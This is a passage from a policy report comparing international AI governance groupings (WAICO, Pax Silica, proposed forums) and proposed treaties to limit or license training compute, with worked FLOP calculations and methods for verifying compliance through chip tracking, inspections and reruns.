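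Participants in the July forum criticized the launch for having few high-level signatories, few African ones and no Western ones, and described it as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. Sudan, Tanzania and Togo signed the following week, so the point about Africa is slightly out of date, but the complaint about commitments is harder to answer. Participants also suggested that China had done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing open models than by making diplomatic promises. Anyone can download those models, whether or not their government has joined WAICO, so membership adds little to what a country can already get. Some participants thought commercial pressure was making Chinese developers less open, and a member's right to use their models could become more valuable if fewer were free to download.

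### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, partly to make its partners' supply chains less dependent on China. In a speech published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, divided the work into membership, policy and projects. Membership has grown quickly. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) counted eleven signatory states earlier in the year. Ten new partners joined at the June 2026 summit, bringing the total to 24. Five are Latin American states (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama), and the others are the EU, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan. Taiwan, where most of the chips come from, endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

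Members sign the *Pax Silica Declaration*, a two-page text of shared beliefs and intentions. It encourages partnerships across the whole supply chain, including "compute and semiconductors", frontier models, data centres, minerals and energy. Signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. They also intend to coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, and to cooperate in enforcing their own policies for protecting sensitive technology. The text does not name China. It is nonbinding and creates no council, secretariat or voting rule.

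In practice, much depends on what each member negotiates with Washington. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* describes a hub-and-spoke model, with one common declaration and separate bilateral agreements between the United States and its partners. This flexible model lets the United States ask each partner for its particular strength, such as Dutch lithography or Chilean minerals, but it also means that partners bargain with the United States one at a time.

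Officials from ten members (Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE, Britain and the United States) signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) describes it as an effort to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. The declaration defines "sensitive technology" to include software, know-how, components and raw materials, and treats ports, energy systems and digital platforms as critical infrastructure, according to 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026). According to the same report, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. Five working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs and technology security.

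Pax Silica's funding is much less certain than its membership. In March the State Department announced that it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign assistance to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains, and hoped that private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to it. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. Even the full $250 million would buy only about 7,400 H100 chips at their launch price, while a frontier project needs at least tens of thousands.

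Even so, one project could matter for compute rules: the "Silicon Highway", the cargo scheme that starts in Panama's ports. It would combine shipping manifests, customs declarations and cryptographic checks to confirm a shipment's contents and origin, and trusted shippers would clear customs faster. With these records, customs officers might notice mismatches like the one between Malaysian exports and Chinese imports of servers. Applications closed on 20 August. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had not confirmed a contract winner, and the public listing still showed total funding of $0, against the $50 million the department had described. A Senate committee has called on the department for a strategy covering Pax Silica.

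Other governments have their own reasons for joining. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to Europe's technological sovereignty, although the initiative is American. Access to American models is another reason. In June the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and the company had to withdraw them briefly. Participants in the July forum said that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that this access would continue. A promise to "endeavor" gives them little reassurance. The participants also asked what the initiative could offer without a public roadmap.

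China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, said on 16 November that AI belonged to all humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles or divide along ideological lines. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the declaration's ten signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

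### Kazakhstan and other states in more than one group

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the June summit in Washington, and three weeks later its deputy prime minister and minister of AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. Georgia has signed the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's convention, so it has accepted, at least in principle, both membership of an organisation led by China and a text on democracy and human rights.

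Neither country has taken on conflicting legal obligations, because the Pax Silica declaration creates none and WAICO's announced aims do not prohibit anything the declaration calls for. For an importing state with two potential suppliers, joining both groups is an easy way to keep its options open. This may become more difficult. Kazakhstan was not among the ten states that signed the San Francisco Declaration, and if the United States makes access to chips depend on strict protection against transfers to China, a member of both groups could face awkward questions about where its hardware and know-how end up.

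Some participants in the July forum worried that the two groups would push the debate on AI governance towards two camps. The overlap between the groups is weak evidence against that, since it consists of one or two states. WAICO and Pax Silica could coexist for years because Pax Silica is mostly about who makes and protects the hardware, while WAICO is mostly about helping countries use AI.

### Sam Altman's proposal for a US-led forum

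OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed another kind of club in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he wants an American-led body of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set accepted standards, analyse the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Altman also thought the body could govern AI companies and protect them from commercial pressure to race ahead unsafely.

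Under the proposal, an importing state would join to get access to the best models and follow the rules to keep it. Pax Silica already has a weak version of this bargain but no safety standards, which Altman's forum would make a condition of access. It is less clear whether a producing state would comply. The United States would lead the body and already has the models, and China makes its own, so the threat of losing access would have the least effect on the two countries with the most compute. Pressure on American companies would have to come from their own government.

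Altman pointed to aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models. Financial standards mostly rely on national regulators to put them into law, while the atomic agency sends inspectors. SiliconANGLE calls enforcement the open question, because inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, whereas developers train models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since inspectors could enter a data centre too. The harder problem is finding out what the chips inside are computing.

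Altman has an obvious conflict of interest in designing a body that would oversee the leading AI company he heads. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported an international watchdog before, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers stricter rules modelled on the American aviation regulator. SiliconANGLE also cites a Brookings recommendation that the G7 accept the industry's help with standards only if governments made the result enforceable. Altman had raised the idea of a forum at the Évian summit, so the G7 would be a plausible place to start one. The proposal covers standards, analysis and access, and the standards could include a limit on compute if the United States and the other members wanted one.

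### The Manchester Compact

The UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human direction. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

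The G20 suits this purpose better than the G7 in one respect, because its members include both the United States and China, along with large importing states such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and South Africa. Most UN members, however, have no seat. Like the G7, it works by consensus, so either of the two main producers could weaken or block the text. It also has no budget of its own, and an agreed text would be a political commitment. The compact's four subjects do not include compute. A duty to disclose risks could cover very large training runs, but only if the negotiators wrote that in.

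The plan overlaps with Guterres's call in Bridgetown a week earlier for a framework with independent evaluation and more openness about incidents. The two could help each other, since a text the G20 had accepted would be easier to bring to the General Assembly in late 2027, but they could equally compete for the same diplomats. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain will be asking others to make promises it has not yet put into law.

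### Talks between the United States and China

A deal between the United States and China would cover most of the world's AI compute and require only two governments to agree. The two countries held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This political statement covered one military use of AI and did not limit compute.

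By 2026 the contacts dealt more with commercial matters. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had used talks in July to defend distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The dispute complicates any bargain about compute because, if a developer can make up for a shortage of chips by training on a rival's outputs, the United States may doubt that a ceiling on chips or training runs would protect its lead. It may want rules on distillation as well.

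Participants in the July forum did not expect a broad settlement. They thought the General Assembly would make little substantive progress that autumn unless the United States and China cooperated on particular issues, and suggested they work on how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models and how to report AI risks to the financial system. Both issues are narrow, and neither would require American inspectors in Chinese data centres or the reverse. They could therefore be easier to agree on than a compute limit, though they would do little to build the trust that inspections need. Participants also warned that distrust was holding back cooperation and that the two countries might adopt different standards for AI agents. States outside the talks would have no vote on the result, though it would affect many of them.

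### Members, binding force and compute compared

| Arrangement | Members | Binding force | Coverage of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories; only the EU had ratified by 23 October 2026 | Binding on its parties once in force | No limits; exempts most work before release |
| G7 and OECD reporting | G7 states lead; developers choose whether to report | Voluntary | No limits; companies report on how they manage risks |
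| WAICO | 38 founding members | Founded by treaty; China was the first to approve it, in November 2026 | Announced aims are cooperation and capacity-building |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories after June 2026; ten signed the November declaration at first | Nonbinding | Supply and protection of chips, data centres and their inputs |
| Altman's forum | Proposed; the United States would lead | Undecided | Access to AI for those who follow the standards |
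| Manchester Compact | Planned for the G20 | Political, if the G20 agrees | Not among its four subjects |
| US–China talks | Two | Political statement in 2024 | No limit in the 2024 statement |

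## Proposed treaties to limit or license compute

The detailed plans for limiting compute come from researchers, who disagree about what a limit is for. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) would let companies keep building frontier models under licence. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of very capable AI, would rather stop companies from building them, perhaps for decades. Their draft treaty appears in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, proposes a "Pause Button" that would let governments halt training when they judged it necessary.

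### Why the designers chose compute

All three proposals use compute as a proxy for what regulators would ideally limit, which is what an AI system can do. Nobody can reliably predict that before training, and once a dangerous model exists, its developer may release it or a thief may copy it. Developers have to obtain compute before training, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. Regulators could instead test finished models, but Al Ramiah and colleagues object that tests for dangerous abilities find only the dangers that the testers have thought of.

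Chips are also easier to control at the source than nuclear technology. Belfield notes that the sensitive goods that nuclear supplier states control each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips, so a treaty could exempt phones, laptops and most servers. In 2024 he expected the burden to fall on five to ten very large companies.

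### Counting the operations in a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes:

total FLOP = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

A chip spends part of its time waiting for data, so in practice it reaches only a share of its top speed, called its utilisation. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second (roughly the speed of an H100), and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The total is 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

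At the same speed and utilisation, clusters of different sizes would need very different times to reach the limits in the three proposals:

| Limit (FLOP) | Where it appears | 16 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues: permission needed above this | 18 days | 7 hours | 4 minutes |
| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues: ceiling on further training of older models | 6 months | 3 days | 42 minutes |
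| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues: ban above this | 5 years | 29 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues: an example of a ceiling | 50 years | 9.5 months | 3 days |
| 10^26 | Belfield: extra scrutiny above this | 500 years | 8 years | 29 days |

These times depend heavily on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed, and calculate that 16 H100s could reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A treaty therefore has to define which operations count. Their proposed treaty counts either the total in the format used or the equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

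A developer with a tenth of the chips can reach the same total by running them ten times as long, so some proposals also limit the speed of a cluster. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^20 operations per second, which is the full speed of the 100,000 chips in the example. An inspector can check a limit on speed by counting chips, but a chip count is not enough to check a limit on a training run.

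### Licences backed by chip exports

Belfield's scheme begins with domestic regulation. A company planning a training run above 10^26 FLOP would have to notify its government. Later it would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually it might need approval before starting, as it would for a rocket launch. It would also report on its security, its large data centres and any very large cloud jobs it ran for foreign customers. Regulators could block the release of a model if independent tests did not show it was acceptably safe.

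An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards, check that states followed them, and help more countries benefit from the technology. Belfield models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency but does not expect inspectors soon. Government AI safety institutes would first test models and share their methods, and states would agree on safeguards at international AI summits. The agency could then check whether companies had kept their promises, and only after that try auditing data centres.

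Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would enforce the regime by refusing to export large quantities of the latest AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. They would first number each advanced chip and log its sales, which might initially require reports from only six companies. Next they would record who was responsible for each chip, carry out random audits and require security features on the chips. In the last phase they would withhold chips from states outside the regime, though a state that came into compliance could buy again. A state that was cut off would keep the chips it already had, but Belfield argues that chips go out of date so quickly that losing future supplies would leave it unable to compete.

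As with Altman's forum, the threat would work best against importing states. The United States would lead the group imposing the penalty, and China would probably be outside it. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely because of hostility between the two countries, China's objections to export controls and fears of espionage. He accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. As for China, he argues that export controls had already cut it off from advanced chips when he wrote, whereas the agreement would offer it renewed access in return for verified assurances. That offer would mean little unless the agency were willing to certify a state that its members distrust.

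### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Their draft forbids anyone to build it. Since nobody knows how much further progress would produce it, the draft also sets limits on training that are meant to stop developers well short:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
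- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state has to submit the developer's code, data and estimated total in advance. The developer may use only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Developers may give models that predate the treaty at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

The ban is strict even by 2025 standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute by the middle of that year. People could keep using those models but could not train new ones on the same scale. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considered safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

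States would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and to gather these clusters in declared facilities. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. States would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would probably refuse to sell AI chips to states outside the treaty, which gives importing states a reason to join.

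An Executive Council would run the treaty by consensus, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council would appoint the head of the technical body, and either member could veto that body's decisions. Other states could suggest amendments, but only the Council could adopt them.

A state that suspected a breach would first ask the accused state for an explanation, due within five days. The Council could then demand closer monitoring, the surrender of hardware, or sanctions. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities concerned, even in a state that had never joined. The other parties would promise not to retaliate if the attack was necessary and proportionate.

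Because the Council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The main restraint on each would be the threat that the other would act alone, which may not reassure two nuclear powers. A state leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and give up or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not have the political will for such a treaty. They sketch six stages that could lead up to it, as a hypothetical path with no dates:

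1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration, building on their 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. They promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and give each other notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, while other states make commitments of their own.
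4. The treaty takes effect.
5. States use the delay to work on making superintelligence safe, and on problems such as misuse and the concentration of power.
6. They apply the solutions and go ahead with superintelligence, keeping the safety arrangements in place.

The first two stages would be worth having even without the later ones, because they reduce the chance that either country misreads the other's AI programme and require little of either country. The difficult step is from the second stage to the third, when countries go from giving notice of a training run to being obliged not to start it.

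### The Pause Button

Al Ramiah and colleagues offer governments a set of controls to combine, but no treaty text. Chipmakers would report the number, specifications and buyers of the advanced chips they produced. Cloud companies would verify the identity of large customers and ask what they were training. Governments would license chip production under national quotas, which they could raise or lower, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled medicines. Export licences would limit how many chips each buyer could get.

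Offline licensing is the proposed mechanism closest to a pause button. Each chip would have a budget of operations and, after using it up, would shut down or slow sharply until an authority issued a new licence. In normal times, the authority could renew licences automatically. To call a pause, it would stop renewing them, and the chips would use up their remaining budgets without anyone having to enter a data centre.

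The size of the budget determines how quickly a pause takes effect. In the 90-day example, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. If that were the budget, a chip with a fresh licence could run for another 90 days after the authority called a pause. A budget a tenth as large would stop it within nine days, but the authority would have to renew every licence ten times as often. A pause would also shut down AI services that hospitals and businesses rely on, unless licences distinguished training from ordinary use.

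A budget for each chip does not limit the size of a training run. A budget of 3.1 × 10^21 is below every limit in the table, but the budgets of 100,000 chips add up to 3.1 × 10^26. The authority would therefore need to know which chips were working together. Al Ramiah and colleagues also recognise that a developer might split one large run into many small ones to stay under a cap.

Offenders could lose their licences, chips or right to export, and could face fines or prosecution. It is less clear who would be in charge. The paper mentions national regulators, a treaty body, an alliance of chip-producing states, and a council under the G7, the OECD or the UN. This choice matters more for a pause than for a standing ban, because somebody has to decide when a pause starts and ends.

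### How a fixed threshold ages

A compute threshold works only if a given ability takes a roughly known amount of compute, and better algorithms keep reducing that amount. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of about six each year. According to Epoch AI, the method compares the rise in models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, and estimates how much of the rise came from better software.

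If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a result that takes C FLOP today will take C ÷ g^t after t years. At sixfold a year, a result that needs 10^26 FLOP now would need 10^26 ÷ 6^3, or about 4.6 × 10^23, in three years, so a developer could match today's model without crossing a limit of 10^24. After a little over five years, the result would need less than 10^22 FLOP, which 16 chips can reach in 18 days. At threefold a year, an older estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the drop below 10^22 would take more than eight years.

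Slow diplomacy has the same effect. If the first three stages of the plan took three years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then achieve what takes about 2 × 10^26 FLOP today, so the treaty would permit models its designers meant to prevent.

These calculations assume that progress continues at its average rate, but actual progress is uneven. One invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. Progress could also slow, and some improvements may only help in very large training runs.

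Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the figure includes the later stages of training and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on checking compute. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, so the strongest may have used more. It adds that the damage to such agreements depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require, which nobody has established.

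A licensing scheme with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would work poorly, since Anthropic could have trained most of its 2026 models without notifying anyone. In 2024, Belfield expected compute to keep growing, from an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, released in 2023, to a possible 2 × 10^29 FLOP for a single run by 2030. Growth at a constant rate between those figures would have reached about 10^27 FLOP in 2026. Belfield warned that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his proposals.

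Belfield also wanted the threshold to rise over time, so that it would cover only a few of the largest training runs. A rising threshold keeps the burden on industry small, but it exempts increasingly capable models each year. This makes sense if the main danger always comes from the newest and largest models. But if a certain level of ability is dangerous whoever has it, the threshold has to fall over time.

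### Lowering the limits and restricting research

The other two proposals allow for this. In the superintelligence treaty, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would expire after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that a panel of experts regularly revise the limit. When a new model used less compute to match the previous best on a broad set of tests, the panel would lower the limit, keeping a wide margin because such tests are imprecise.

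Lower limits are harder to enforce. To keep the same margin of safety, the largest cluster that may go unmonitored has to shrink as fast as the limit does. If the limit fell threefold a year, the allowance of 16 H100s would shrink to about 0.6 of one chip after three years, or to 0.07 if the limit fell sixfold a year. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible, and think it would be wrong to try.

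The limit starts low partly to postpone this problem. Setting a ban at 10^24 instead of 10^26 delays it by about two and a half years at sixfold a year, but everyone goes without the useful models that developers would have trained between those two limits.

The proposal would address this mainly by slowing algorithmic progress too. The technical body would sort sensitive research into work that states must monitor and work they must ban. The restricted topics include better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways to train across scattered clusters, and more efficient AI chips. States would have to punish banned research and could not fund it, teach it or publish it. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in organisations they considered risky. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

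Such a ban could be useful even if it were imperfect. If it cut annual efficiency gains from sixfold to 1.5-fold, three years of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3.4 instead of 216. Enforcing it would be difficult. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, but some 70,000 people attend the top conferences and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments would be monitoring the jobs and publications of people who had done nothing wrong. The nearest US precedent is a law that makes nuclear weapons research secret by default, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that law violates free speech.

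The draft's designers concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that if a treaty limits only compute, progress will continue through algorithms. This is hard to dispute, but it means that a postponement lasting decades would depend on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

AI systems can also do research. The draft lets people keep running existing models, and its designers judged that the models available in August 2025 did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer. That judgement is now out of date. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control what models do after training, which Scher and colleagues expected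 to be more invasive.

### Limits on something other than a training run

AI companies have begun to discuss measures that might stay useful for longer than limits on compute. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each laboratory adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Better algorithms lower the loss just as more compute does, so nobody would have to revise the limit whenever a more efficient method appeared.

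However, Kaplan, who welcomed the proposal, explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still produce a more capable system.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limits on how a company divides its compute. In its example, the share for research on new capabilities falls from 66% to 20%, while 51% serves customers. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, so such a limit should slow algorithmic progress as well as large training runs. Governments would not have to ban any research topic.

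Somebody would have to decide what counts as capabilities research, and companies would be tempted to label such work as something else. Dean and Larsen say their basic method could not withstand such mislabeling, but think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6%. Anthropic has already published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute, without accepting a limit. A treaty could make either disclosure or a limit an obligation for states, but each government would need access to its companies' internal records, and rival governments would have to believe its reports.

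## How compliance with a compute agreement could be checked

Governments that agreed to limit compute would need verification, meaning ways to check that the other parties are keeping the agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: confirming that what a state declares about its compute is accurate and within the rules, and making sure that it has not left anything out.

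Suppose an American cloud company has built a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips in a state that imports them, and that state has joined a treaty requiring permission for any training run above 10^26 FLOP. The data centre draws about 100 megawatts and, at 40% utilisation, could finish a run of that size in 29 days. No international body inspects AI data centres today. The closest working model is the enforcement of American export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes methods for enforcing those controls that could be in use within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could later help to monitor international agreements.

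### Sales records and a registry of owners

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) proposes tracking every new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation. This is feasible because so few companies do the early steps. The later steps are more complicated, since Nvidia sells some chips directly to their users, while others pass through server builders such as Dell or through a few large distributors that supply many small resellers.

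An inspector would pick a random sample of the data centre's chips and compare their purchase orders, invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. This would show who bought the chips, how many arrived and whether the totals agree. The companies would have to reveal their customers and quantities, but not what the chips do. Avellar and Grunewald rate these checks as low in effectiveness on their own, because people can forge documents and hide ownership behind other companies.

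A registry would turn the paper trail into a standing record of each chip's serial number, owner and location. Public data already provide some of this information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, or ten times as many as in the imaginary data centre. Finding where the chips are is harder. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has found the buildings that hold about 15% of them. A rival could also use a complete registry to estimate how much computing power a country could mobilise, so governments may disagree about who should have access.

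### Declaring the site

The host state would then declare the data centre. Before any visit, the operator would hand over an inventory of serial numbers, a map of the racks, the delivery logs and the names of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors would learn from these records how large the site is and where each chip should be. American rules already require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from some approved foreign data centres.

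Chips can also help confirm their location. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. A reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within four milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres, which rules out China but doesn't identify the building.

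The host reveals little beyond the location. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. By comparison, the chips in this one data centre would have cost about $3.4 billion. The method works only once the chips are installed and connected, so it cannot locate a shipment in transit, and a determined state might still defeat it.

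Nvidia is developing location checks of this kind, but in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking rules in the Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. In mid-November Congress was still negotiating the bill as part of its annual defence legislation.

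### The inspection

Inspectors on site would count the racks, check serial numbers against the registry and confirm that the machines are switched on and working. They could check a random sample instead of all 100,000 chips. If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing, a random sample of *k* chips will include at least one missing chip with a probability of about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With 1% missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including one.

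On-site inspections require the host to let outsiders into the building, where they will see its layout, cooling and networking. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but costly and invasive. Inspectors can also be deceived. In a 2026 indictment, American prosecutors alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had staged an inspection using replicas that did not work, after the real servers had gone to China. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March mentions "periodic" on-site audits, but Rehman (2026) argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that visits should be random or at very short notice.

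Staff could instead carry a camera through the building while an inspector tells them where to go. This would cost less than a visit, but a video is easier to stage. Inspectors could also name a few chips by serial number and ask the operator to send them to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. Avellar and Grunewald have American embassies in mind, but a treaty body could use its own offices. This would add little work, because operators already remove chips that develop faults. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% each year for this reason. At that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year.

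### What the chips computed

Counting chips does not show whether anyone has used them for a forbidden training run. The same hardware can train a model or run one for customers, and the treaty in this example restricts only the training. Power use and network traffic give a rough indication of which is happening. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that software has used such signals to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The operators in those tests cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to mislead it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) raises the same concern. Even with honest operators, an error rate of one in twenty would cause many false alarms at a site that runs thousands of jobs.

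A stronger check is to rerun some of the work. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data used in between. The verifier picks a few intervals at random, repeats the computation and checks whether the results match the saved copies. This can show that a declared run took place as described. The developer must make its code, data and model available for the rerun.

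Inspectors could then add up the declared jobs and compare the total with what the site could have done. In 90 days the data centre can perform about 3.1 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation. If its declared jobs came to 2 × 10^26, the remaining 1.1 × 10^26 would be enough for a secret run above the threshold. But if utilisation was actually 30%, the site could have performed only 2.3 × 10^26 operations, and the gap would shrink to 0.3 × 10^26. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of utilisation, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

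### Handling a suspected breach

A gap like this could come from a cheating operator, a faulty meter or an honest mistake in the records. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, proposes a procedure based on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Routine checks would use automatic logs and scheduled reviews. Closer scrutiny would follow if the pattern of computing did not match the declared work, a report did not arrive, or a third party supplied credible evidence of a breach.

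The host would have to reveal more at this stage, perhaps by sharing detailed job logs and giving access to staff. Baker and colleagues think interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers need relatively little preparation, although their value depends on how many people know about the breach and how loyal they are. If the host refused to cooperate, the other parties could treat the refusal as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

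Under Gomes's scheme, a first failure would lead to mandatory corrections and closer monitoring. If the problem continued, the site would lose its certification and some of its connections to certified infrastructure. Serious or repeated violations would go to a multilateral enforcement body, and member states could respond by cutting off exports or access to shared compute. As with the IAEA, the penalties would depend on what those states were willing to impose.

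### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

A rerun is the most informative of these checks but also the most dangerous for the host, because it could expose a model that may have cost billions of dollars to develop, and a thief needs only one copy. Governments have similar worries about military work. They might accept a check whose result the inspector could trust without seeing the underlying data, and engineers have been working on several ways to do this.

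One method uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The chip signs a report of the software running in the enclave, a step called attestation, and each side checks the report before sending its data. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Double Blind Evals* with a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and safety tests that outside organisations wanted to keep private. The enclave ran the tests on an Nvidia H100 and released only the overall scores, without showing Google the questions or the testers the model. A similar trial by Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute in 2024 used only GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data.

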